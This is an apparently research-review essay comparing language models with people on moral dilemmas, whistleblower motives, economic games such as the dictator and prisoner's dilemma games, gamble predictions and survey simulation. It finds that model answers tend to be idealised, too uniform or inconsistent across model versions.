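In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models either to emulate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas or to advise on them. Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, as one would expect if models idealise people.

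The other dilemmas set the benefits of an act against a moral rule that forbids it. People have an *omission bias* in such cases, meaning that they prefer doing nothing to doing something with the same consequences, and the models' bias was stronger. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* later gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from earlier studies of people, with similar results. The models avoided direct harm in cases where people more often endorsed it, including torture and the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man off a bridge would save several others.

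In their second study, with 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people didn't have. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first answer means staying and the second means leaving.

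Researchers need both wordings to separate a model's reluctance to act from its preference for answering "no". Suppose people choose to act half the time, while a model chooses to act 20% of the time when "yes" means acting and 50% when "no" means acting. The model's average is 35%, which is 15 points below people's and reflects its reluctance to act. The 30-point difference between the wordings comes from its preference for "no". A study that used only the first wording would have attributed the whole 30-point gap between the model and people to reluctance.

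The third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The fourth compared models with and without fine-tuning to look for a cause. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, identifies them as three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned for chat, and CENTAUR. The comparison suggested that chatbot training had introduced the biases. That fits the account of post-training as sharpening and shifting a model's answers, but the shift isn't necessarily a moral improvement, since answering "no" to both versions of a question doesn't express a moral position.

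Small changes in presentation affect many results of this kind. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral choices, and argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements are untenable. This objection applies less to Cheung and colleagues' study than to most, because they set out to measure an effect of wording, among other things.

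### What a whistleblower wanted

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested whether models that agree with people's verdicts also agree with them about motives. In their scenario, a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, a public authority or a national newspaper.

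Each respondent read one version and rated Dr Bauer on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty. They also rated 12 statements about motives, covering duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), helping others, self-interest and hostility ("wanted to harm others"). All ratings ran from 1 to 6. The human data came from an earlier study with two samples, of 125 and 742 people. The five models answered 200 times for each version of the story, as German members of the public whose age, gender and student status resembled those of the samples.

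The models did well on character as measured by correlation, the usual standard. Their average ratings for the four versions correlated at 0.90 or more with those of the smaller sample of people. With only four averages, though, a high correlation is weak evidence of agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it gave almost the same rating to a Dr Bauer who kept quiet (4.09) and one who went to the newspaper (4.08). People rated them 2.70 and 3.38.

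The motives were much further apart, especially when Dr Bauer went to the press:

| Rating of Dr Bauer after telling a newspaper | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 4.08 | 5.61 | 5.78 | 5.90 | 4.89 | 5.51 |
| Helping others | 2.80 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 5.12 | 3.04 | 5.16 |
| Self-interest | 3.56 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.32 | 1.70 |
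| Hostility | 3.68 | 1.32 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 2.63 | 1.67 |
| Good character | 3.38 | 4.36 | 4.51 | 3.71 | 4.08 | 4.55 |

Every model errs in the same direction in every row. People thought that someone who goes to a newspaper probably acts partly out of duty and partly to hurt a colleague. The models rated Dr Bauer as dutiful and kind, with hardly any malice. Averaged over all versions of the story, the models rated duty 0.70 points and helping others 1.13 points higher than people did, and self-interest 0.91 points and hostility 1.07 points lower.

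The models may just use the scale differently. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses had the maximum rating for all three statements about duty, and people seldom give such uniformly high ratings. Wu and Dreher reply that rescaling wouldn't remove the disagreement. When Dr Bauer spoke up instead of keeping quiet, people's ratings for wanting to help others barely changed (−0.01), while the models' ratings rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Stretching or shifting the scale can't turn a change of about zero into increases that large.

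People who thought Dr Bauer hostile tended to rate the physician's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. This difference is harder to interpret, because a model that almost never attributes hostility gives little variation to analyse.

When Dr Bauer said nothing, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b rated the physician as more self-interested than people did (4.78 and 4.64, compared with 3.80) and rated the physician's character as worse. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama gave kinder ratings than people did. "Idealised" is therefore not quite the right description for at least two of the models. Those two attributed good motives to the act they rated favourably and selfish motives to the one they didn't, whereas people's views of Dr Bauer were more mixed. Grizzard's team found a similar pattern in ratings of acts, where good acts were rated better and bad ones worse.

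The evidence is limited to one scenario and five models, and Wu and Dreher hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The smaller human sample came from a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, and only about 30 people read each version. The larger sample, from an online panel, gave the newspaper version similar ratings for helping others, self-interest and hostility (3.74). It rated duty (3.49) and character (2.83) more than half a point lower, even further from the models' ratings. The gap between people and models is therefore unlikely to be due to an unusual group of respondents. We can't tell from the ratings whether the models have no concept of a malicious whistleblower or have one that doesn't affect their answers. That would require measurements inside the models.

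Dr Bauer is also fictional, so there is no fact about what the physician wanted. The models had to simulate how members of the public would see the physician, and they would still be wrong about that even though people may be too suspicious and most real whistleblowers may be as well-meaning as the models' answers suggest.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

Wu and Dreher's models played other people. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models about the same kind of situation in three different ways. Someone witnesses a crime, and the person responsible is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a burglary or a fraud at one of four levels of severity, from padding an expense claim by $20 to beating someone until they need hospital care. The prompt then asks for a yes or no to one of three questions:

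- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

The first concerns the injunctive norm and the second the descriptive one. With several wordings for each crime and relationship, there were 1,296 prompts in total. Six models received them, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

On average, the models said that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases. When asked whether people do report, they said "yes" in only about half the cases, and much less often for friends and family than for strangers. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, said that it was right to report a best friend for a serious burglary but that people don't, because of loyalty and the fear of betraying a friend. When asked about themselves, the models again said "yes" in more than 90% of cases.

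When asked directly how people behave, the models say that loyalty matters a lot, but they set it aside when the question is about themselves. They therefore don't simply believe that everyone behaves well. This supports the suggestion in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* and by Shapira and colleagues that models' choices lean towards what people approve of. A researcher who asks a model "Do you report it?" and treats the reply as typical of people would also get a very different answer from one who asks the model what people do.

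The models had to answer yes or no, so "about half" is the share of cases in which they answered that people would report the crime, not an estimate of the share of people who would. A model that estimated that 40% of witnesses would report each crime could answer "no" every time and score 0%, while an estimate of 60% could produce a score of 100%. The experiment shows that the models distinguish what is right from what is usual, but it can't show how many people they expect to do the right thing.

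It also does not show whether they are correct. In a small human check, four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' answers followed theirs closely, with an average rank correlation above 0.9. But the annotators had to say whether each case *should* be reported. Their answers are a standard for judgements of what people should do, and the paper uses them to validate predictions of what people would do. All four agreed in only 61% of cases, so even what is right was less clear to them than to the models. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that it has no data on what people would really do in these scenarios.

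The pattern was also not consistent across the four post-trained versions of OLMo, an open model family, that the study tested. In one version's answers, people reported in 75% of cases, but reporting was right in only 58%. In the other three versions' answers, reporting was right more often than people did it, and the model's own choices were closer to its judgements of what is right. Because all four versions were post-trained, the comparison can't show whether post-training created the gap.

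### Looking good on questionnaires

People present themselves well on questionnaires, as the reports of weekly church attendance showed. Psychologists call this *socially desirable responding*. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found the same bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models answered a standard 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. Their answers shifted towards the traits people like, with higher scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower scores for neuroticism.

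Since a simulated respondent should exaggerate as real ones do, what matters is how much the model adds. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can move and whether a different questionnaire would hold them in place. They wrote 50 personas with known personality profiles and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play each one twice, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. The size of the effect on a trait is

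d = average shift towards the desirable end / standard deviation of the shifts

In the ordinary format, the persona rates 60 statements one at a time, on a seven-point scale from very inaccurate to very accurate, so it can rate itself as kind, organised, calm and curious all at once. In a *forced choice*, it picks between two statements about different traits that are about equally desirable. If a persona has to say whether it is more considerate or more imaginative, neither answer makes it look better. Okada and colleagues made 30 such pairs from the same 60 statements, using desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that they checked against human norms.

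Nine models and five traits gave 45 possible shifts. In the ordinary format, all 45 were statistically significant and similar in size to the shifts in people told to fake their answers. Under forced choice, only four were significant. But the forced-choice scores tracked the personas' true profiles less closely, although most correlations stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because forced choice gave 30 answers instead of 60.

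This is good evidence that the format matters, but weaker evidence that models idealise people. Okada and colleagues told the models to look good, and a model that couldn't do so would be a worse simulator of job applicants. The 2024 study is more relevant to idealisation, because its models leaned towards the desirable answers without being told to. Peng and colleagues saw signs of the same tendency in digital twins, whose answers could be compared with a real person's. Forced choice also has no obvious equivalent for many moral questions, such as whether you would report a friend for burglary, because nobody can write two equally admirable answers to them.

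### Whether a model should have ordinary morals

A natural reply to much of this evidence is that the models are behaving as they should. An assistant should have good values, and nobody wants one that lies or pads expense claims as often as the average person. If its moral choices differ from the public's, the public may be wrong. Scientific American reports a study in which 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence, also criticise the field for concentrating on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios. Matching those judgments doesn't show that a model can reason well about a new case.

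The reply is correct for a model's own choices. GPT-5 mini's answer that it would report a burglar who is a friend is not a claim about people, so there is no human percentage it should have matched. But some departures from human judgement are not improvements, such as when a model's advice flips because the question changes from "do you leave?" to "do you stay?", or when a model rates running a marathon to win as deeply unethical.

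The reply fails when the question is about other people. Consider a nurse who discovers false billing at her hospital and asks an assistant whether she should go to the press, what it would do in her place, and what her colleagues would think of her. Good values should shape the first two answers, but the third depends on her colleagues. If the assistant answers as the models in Wu and Dreher's experiment did, it will tell her that they will see someone who wants to help, when the human ratings suggest that many will suspect her of wanting to hurt a colleague. She might go to the press anyway, but she would be unprepared for the reaction. Good values are therefore a reason for the assistant to describe people accurately, so that it can warn her.

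A flattering picture of people could do some good, because people may behave better when they think others do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* draws on work by Deutchman and colleagues, who found that people revise their moral beliefs when they learn what others do. But this also makes a false picture more serious, since it would change people's morals by misinforming them. The benefit would also go to society at large, while the harm would fall on whoever relied on the answer, such as the nurse. An assistant can encourage her with true statements, for instance that people in the study still rated a physician who went to the newspaper above one who kept quiet.

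Role-play is less clear-cut, because a developer may have reasons not to let a model voice spite or prejudice, even as a character. The model can then decline, so the researcher knows that answers are missing. If it gives kindly answers instead, the researcher can't tell that anything is wrong.

Only some of these experiments asked the models to answer as people would. The question "Do you report it?" came with no persona, so the models could reasonably answer for themselves, and their high rate of reporting is not an error about people. Wu and Dreher told their models to answer as an ordinary member of the public who was not an expert in ethics, so the missing suspicion is an error about people. Cheung and colleagues asked models both to emulate people and to give advice, and the extra altruism is an error only in the emulation task.

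Models can misjudge people's ethics even when they aren't making a choice themselves. Mohammad Atari, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his colleagues tested how well models know the moral concerns of different populations. According to PsyPost, the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. Atari points out that people misjudge other groups too, and that liberals and conservatives, for example, misjudge each other in predictable ways. That makes the models' mistake easier to understand, but an assistant can have good values without underestimating how much people outside the West care about morality.

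## Experiments on choices, cooperation and rationality

Economists study generosity and trust with games in which each choice changes what the players earn, whereas people can judge a moral scenario without losing anything. Many thousands of people have played these games, so researchers can give a language model the same instructions and compare its choices with theirs.

### The games

Three games come up in most of the studies:

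- *Dictator game.* One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing. People give about 28% on average.
- *Trust game.* An investor sends any part of a sum to a banker, the experimenter triples it, and the banker decides how much to send back. A selfish banker returns nothing, and an investor who expects that sends nothing. People send about half and return about 37% of what they could.
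- *Public goods game.* Four players have $20 each and choose how much to put into a shared pot. Each then receives half of the pot's total, whatever they put in. If all four contribute everything, each ends with $40. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends with $50, and the others get $30. This is called *free-riding*. When people play ten rounds of a similar game, they contribute about half of their money at first and about 15% by the end.

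Two other games are closely related. The *ultimatum game* is a dictator game in which the second player can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) took these human averages from earlier experiments and warns that most participants were from rich Western countries. A model that missed the averages might still resemble people elsewhere.

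### Generous chatbots in 2023 and 2024

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT play each role in these games 30 times. They compared the results with the choices of 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played on a classroom platform.

On average, the chatbots were more generous than people. GPT-4 offered exactly half in every dictator and ultimatum game. A substantial share of people gave nothing as dictators, returned nothing as bankers or contributed nothing to the public good, but neither chatbot ever did any of these. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 92% of the time and GPT-3.5 77%, compared with 45% of people. The total variation distance between GPT-4's choices and people's was therefore 0.47. The exception was the second player's role in the ultimatum game, where GPT-4 most often said it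 would accept as little as $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would do.

Mei and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player put on the other's earnings. They assumed that a player maximises

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

and looked for the b that best explained the choices. A purely selfish player has a b of 1, and one who values both payoffs equally has a b of 0.5. The best fit was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people, so by this measure the average difference was modest.

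People and GPT-4 differed more clearly in the spread of their choices. People's choices formed several peaks, for example with some investors sending everything and others very little, while GPT-4's were tightly bunched. Mei and colleagues caution that the two spreads aren't comparable, because one comes from a single chatbot answering repeatedly and the other from thousands of people. One person who played the dictator game 30 times might also give about the same amount each time. The narrow spread is a problem when researchers treat 30 runs of a model as 30 people.

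It also helped GPT-4 to pass the study's version of the Turing test. The test drew one choice from the chatbot and one from the human data, and counted as more human whichever choice was more common among people. GPT-4 won 45% of these comparisons and lost 31%. If 50% of people chose A, 30% chose B and 20% chose C, a program that always chose A would win half of its comparisons and tie the rest, even though its total variation distance from people would be 0.50. Passing this test therefore shows that a chatbot makes choices typical of people, but doesn't show that its choices over many runs would be distributed like a population's.

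*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the games with models from five companies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the main models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral cooperated every time, GPT-4o 94% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60%. Most models also split money more evenly than people did. No model closely matched the distribution of human choices. An old version of GPT-3.5 came nearest, probably because its choices were relatively varied. Later versions of GPT-4 mostly made less varied choices than earlier ones. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that groups of models were more cooperative and more homogeneous than human groups.

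### Newer models range from selfish to very cooperative

The generosity of the early chatbots turned out not to be a general property of language models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. These are some of their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma:

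| Model | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Claude Haiku models | 39–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |
| People, in one-round games | about 37% |

People cooperate at a rate near the middle of the models' range. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose over successive generations of Google's, so a researcher using models to stand in for people could reverse a finding about human cooperation by switching to a newer model. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from single-round games, whereas the models played repeated games, in which a player facing constant defectors has good reason to defect too.

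The last round gives a better comparison with people, because Affonso has human figures for repeated games. Only 10–20% of people still cooperate in the final round, when nobody can punish a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more often than that, at 57%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, so it cooperated less than people do once defection could no longer be punished.

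*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. It describes the differences as consistent in direction, with models being fairer, more cooperative or closer to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%.

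That consistency is weaker than it seems, because fairness and equilibrium often require opposite behaviour. The equilibrium in the dictator game is to give nothing, and people give about 28%. A model that gave 50% would be fairer than people and one that gave 0% would be closer to equilibrium, so either result would fit the pattern. Several studies in the review report models that are less generous or more calculating than people. Llama 3 cooperated less than both its predecessor and GPT-3.5, and a study of the ultimatum game found that stronger reasoning moved models' play towards the theoretical solution and away from human results. Teo took most of the figures from the studies' abstracts, and two of the studies in the review's table had no human participants.

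The clearest cases of ungenerous play come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that these models free-ride more in public goods games. A model that works out that it gets back only 50 cents for each dollar it contributes has an obvious reason to keep the money.

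Teo's review suggests that models and people play differently because people's limited ability to calculate makes them deviate from the textbook solution, while a model retrieves that solution from its training text. This could explain why reasoning models free-ride, but not why GPT-4 split its money evenly in the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to give nothing. Post-training is a more plausible source of GPT-4's generosity. In Teo's later experiments with the Qwen 2.5 family, the instruction-tuned models began the public goods game with higher contributions than the base models.

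A model that appears generous when questioned may play less generously in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to separate questions, then used those preferences to predict how the models would play. In every game, every model earned more than predicted. In the public goods game, the Muse and Qwen models' answers implied a fairly balanced division, but their choices gave them high payoffs and their partners low ones.

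### How groups of simulated players change over time

Social scientists also build whole groups of simulated people and watch how they interact. Bin Tareaf tested this use in August 2026 with twelve open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each model played against copies of itself. The averages for four of them were:

| Average | People | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
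|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Public goods contribution, round 1 | 50% | 15% | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| Public goods contribution, round 10 | 15% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 40% | 49% | 22% | 22% | 47% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, none of the twelve models cooperated at a rate within the human range. Ten cooperated more than 70% of the time, and two less than 10%.

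In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed close to the human average in the first round, but none did by round ten. People contribute less as the game goes on, whereas seven of the models contributed more, three didn't change and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. Contributions from a simple program that contributes when others do, based on an older theory of human behaviour, fell from 48% to 7%. A town that used these models to simulate neighbours sharing the upkeep of a park could therefore predict contributions accurately in the first month but badly overestimate them by the end of the year.

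Cooperation rates often varied very little between runs. Across 30 runs, the standard deviation was 0 for Qwen3-8B, 5 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 19 for Llama 3.1. These figures measure differences between simulated groups, so they can't be compared directly with differences between people.

The benchmark compares the full distribution of models' choices with people's in only one game. Each player requests between 11 and 20 points and receives that many. A player who requests exactly one point less than the other receives 20 more. The most common human choice is 17. Error is measured as the average number of points a model's requests would have to move to match the human distribution. It was about 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, the best model, and 5.7 for Qwen3-4B, the worst.

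Teo's experiments with Qwen 2.5 models show why making a model's output more random doesn't reproduce the variation in human choices. In the game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People average about 37, with clusters at several numbers because some think further ahead than others. Each model's guesses clustered at only one or two numbers, and the largest model gave 44.44 at every level of randomness. More randomness can widen a single peak, but it doesn't create the separate clusters that appear when people think different numbers of steps ahead.

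High cooperation also doesn't always mean a model is acting generously. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. Qwen3-8B, which had cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma, accepted all 540 offers, even those of only 10 points, so it seems not to have responded to the payoffs at all. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced another model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, which is hard to explain as a change in how much it valued its partner. The only reasoning model in the test was also the only model that rejected offers below 40 points and accepted the rest.

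The benchmark includes no frontier models, so its results are evidence about the small, cheap models that researchers can run thousands of times. Affonso's results suggest that larger models may play quite differently.

### Predicting how people gamble

In nearly all of these games, the models chose for themselves. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, instead asked models to predict what people would choose in 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large collection of human decisions about gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

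The standard of rationality was *expected value*, the sum of each possible payoff times its probability. Take a choice between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble has an expected value of $50, so a person who maximised expected value would take it, though many people would prefer the certain $40. The study calculated how closely choices followed this rule and how closely the models' predictions followed people's real choices:

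| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |

When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the higher expected value. When they answered directly, they predicted less rational choices, but their predictions were noisy. GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers were consistent with it sometimes ignoring the probabilities.

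Reasoning slightly improved GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices, but its average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. After reasoning, the models gave one definite answer to each problem, while people were often divided. If 60% of people choose a gamble and the model's prediction amounts to 100%, the squared error is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, even though the model has the majority right. This accounts for some of the mismatch, but the models also assumed too much rationality when asked what proportion of people would choose each option. In one variation, GPT-4o predicted what monkeys would choose, and its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

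Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be partly responsible, because it removes mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the text that models learn from. People make a similar assumption about each other. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants ranked 47 choices that someone had made between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing a blue sweet over a red and a green one together suggests a stronger liking for blue than taking a blue sweet when nothing else is on offer. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally. When GPT-4o reasoned before ranking the choices, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants'.

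So the models' picture of people is closer to people's picture of each other than to how people behave. This may be why their simulated decisions seem convincing to human readers. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices on the same gambles. They cite earlier work in which people underestimated how much risk sways others. That error is in the same direction as the models' but may be smaller.

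The models in this study date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. The effect was larger in more capable models, so it could have grown since. But stronger models may also have learned more about how people depart from expected value, and may apply this when predicting their choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave newer models experiments designed to reveal human biases. The more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but were often rational on questions about beliefs. The models were answering for themselves, so the results don't show how the models would predict people's answers. Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins comes closer to testing that. The twins were too rational, and using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't make them more accurate overall.

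### Predicting the results of whole experiments

Many researchers care more about what would make people more generous than about how generous they are. They randomly assign people to different conditions and measure the *treatment effect*, the difference in average outcomes. A model can predict this effect correctly even if it overestimates people's generosity. Suppose 40% of people donate after an ordinary appeal and 50% after a new one, but a model predicts 70% and 80%. The model overestimates the donation rate by 30 percentage points in both conditions, but it correctly predicts that the new appeal adds 10 points.

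Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that hadn't been published and so couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data, which means memory of published results can't explain the accuracy. The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

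The correlation of 0.85 is among the best results for simulated participants, and it is useful for practical tasks such as choosing which of ten messages to test. But like the correlations for moral ratings, it would be the same if every predicted effect were twice as large as the real one.

In *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) reran 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, 73–81% of the main effects replicated, but only 46–63% of the interactions did. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, for example if an apology calms customers only when the company was at fault. The models' effects were often much larger than people's. When the original study had found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one in 68–83% of cases.

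The narrow spread of models' answers could produce inflated effects by itself. Psychologists usually report an effect in standard deviations:

d = difference between the averages / standard deviation of the answers

Suppose a message raises people's average rating by 0.5 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standardized effect, which is the rise divided by the standard deviation, is 0.33. If a model also predicts a rise of 0.5 points but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, its standardized effect is 1.0, three times as large. With so little variation, a difference too small to detect in real people's answers also becomes statistically significant. A company that used such a simulation to screen messages might pick the right one but greatly overestimate its effect, or pay for a campaign that has no effect.

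### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

General chatbots may make these errors only because they learn from text about people and from raters' preferences. If so, training a model on people's actual choices would remove the errors. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B, called Centaur, on choices made by over 60,000 people. Schröder and colleagues tested this same model on reworded moral scenarios.

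They then tested it on participants whose choices they had left out of the training. The score was cross-entropy, the penalty that developers use in pre-training, so lower is better:

| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, each built for one kind of task | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B before this training | 0.58 | 56% |

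This score penalises idealisation, because a model that gave the rational option a probability close to 100% would lose heavily whenever someone chose differently. Centaur also predicted behaviour in versions of the experiments with new cover stories and changed rules. Binz and Schulz had earlier trained another language model on human choices between the gambles that Liu and colleagues used, and it performed about as well as specialised machine-learning models. So language models can represent how people gamble, at least if they are trained on enough examples.

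Critics have mainly questioned whether Centaur understands the tasks. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced an experiment's instructions with an order to choose a particular option, Centaur often kept giving answers typical of the original task. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. This greatly exaggerates human ability, even though Centaur was trained specifically to imitate people. Centaur also did no better than the original Llama model on the reworded moral scenarios, which supports the critics.

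Centaur's task is also easier than predicting a stranger's choices, because it sees a participant's earlier choices in the experiment before it predicts the next one. Someone who has picked the left-hand slot machine nine times will probably pick it again. Training on choices therefore gives good predictions for experiments similar to those in the training data, but the evidence for new situations is mixed. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues report better results for new situations in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They trained a much smaller model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the human distribution.

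### Whether the picture of people's choices is idealised

"Idealised" describes how models represent human choices less well than it describes how they represent human moral judgement. All five models that judged a whistleblower's motives overstated the wish to do right and understated the wish to hurt someone. In the prisoner's dilemma, some current models cooperate about twice as often as people, while others almost never cooperate.

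Part of the difficulty is that kindness and rationality conflict. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the kind choice is to cooperate and the self-interested, "rational" choice is to defect, so a model can't be both kinder and more rational than people there. GPT-4 in 2023 made people look too kind, and a reasoning model that free-rides makes them look too calculating. A researcher who corrected for one of these errors when the model made the other would make the results worse.

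The evidence that models idealise people is stronger for gambles, where nobody else's interests are involved and the ideal is clear. The 2024 models overestimated people's rationality in gambles even when the question was explicitly about people. The games provide much less evidence, because a model's even split of its own $100 doesn't show how it expects others to divide theirs. To test whether models overestimate people's generosity, researchers would have to ask the models what share of players in the dictator game give nothing, and compare the answers with the human data.

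## Measurements inside models and across stages of training

When a model simulates a public that is too uniform or too kind, it may have learned an inaccurate picture of people, or it may have learned an accurate one that its simulated answers don't reflect. Asking a different question may produce the right percentages, but only if the model learned them. To find out whether it did, researchers can compare its simulated answers with its own description of the public. With open models, they can also compare versions from before and after post-training and take measurements inside the models.

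### One model, asked in two ways

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could not pick among three options according to stated odds. They also tested it on 100 Pew opinion questions from OpinionQA, each with a five-point answer scale. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the percentages for the whole public in a single reply. The estimated percentages were closer to Pew's results, with a total variation distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the persona answers.

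The persona answers did badly because they hardly varied. The team had GPT-4o answer 20 of the questions as each of five personas, repeating each pairing of question and persona 50 times. For 57 of these 100 pairings, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times, and for 80, a single answer made up more than 90% of the replies.

The distance was no better, at 0.48, when the team based the personas on the people who had actually answered each question, so the choice of personas did not cause the poor match. Describing also worked better on subjects that GPT-4o knew less well. On the 25 questions it described worst, the percentages it gave were still closer to Pew's results (0.34) than the persona answers were (0.49).

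Models show the same weakness in tests with stated odds, which don't involve opinions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of tries. When told not to choose 42, it chose 37 in 52% of tries. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for one random answer at a time, including telling the model about its bias, and the average distance from the stated odds never fell below 0.43. When they asked for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities, the distance fell to 0.03. The model wrote the list in almost the same order every time, which 20 independent draws would not produce, so the list is really a description of the odds.

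One of the failed methods would have worked if the model had picked numbers evenly between 0 and 1. To answer A 70% of the time, the model was supposed to make up a random number in that range and say A if the number was below 0.7. It followed the rule correctly, but every number it made up was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always said A.

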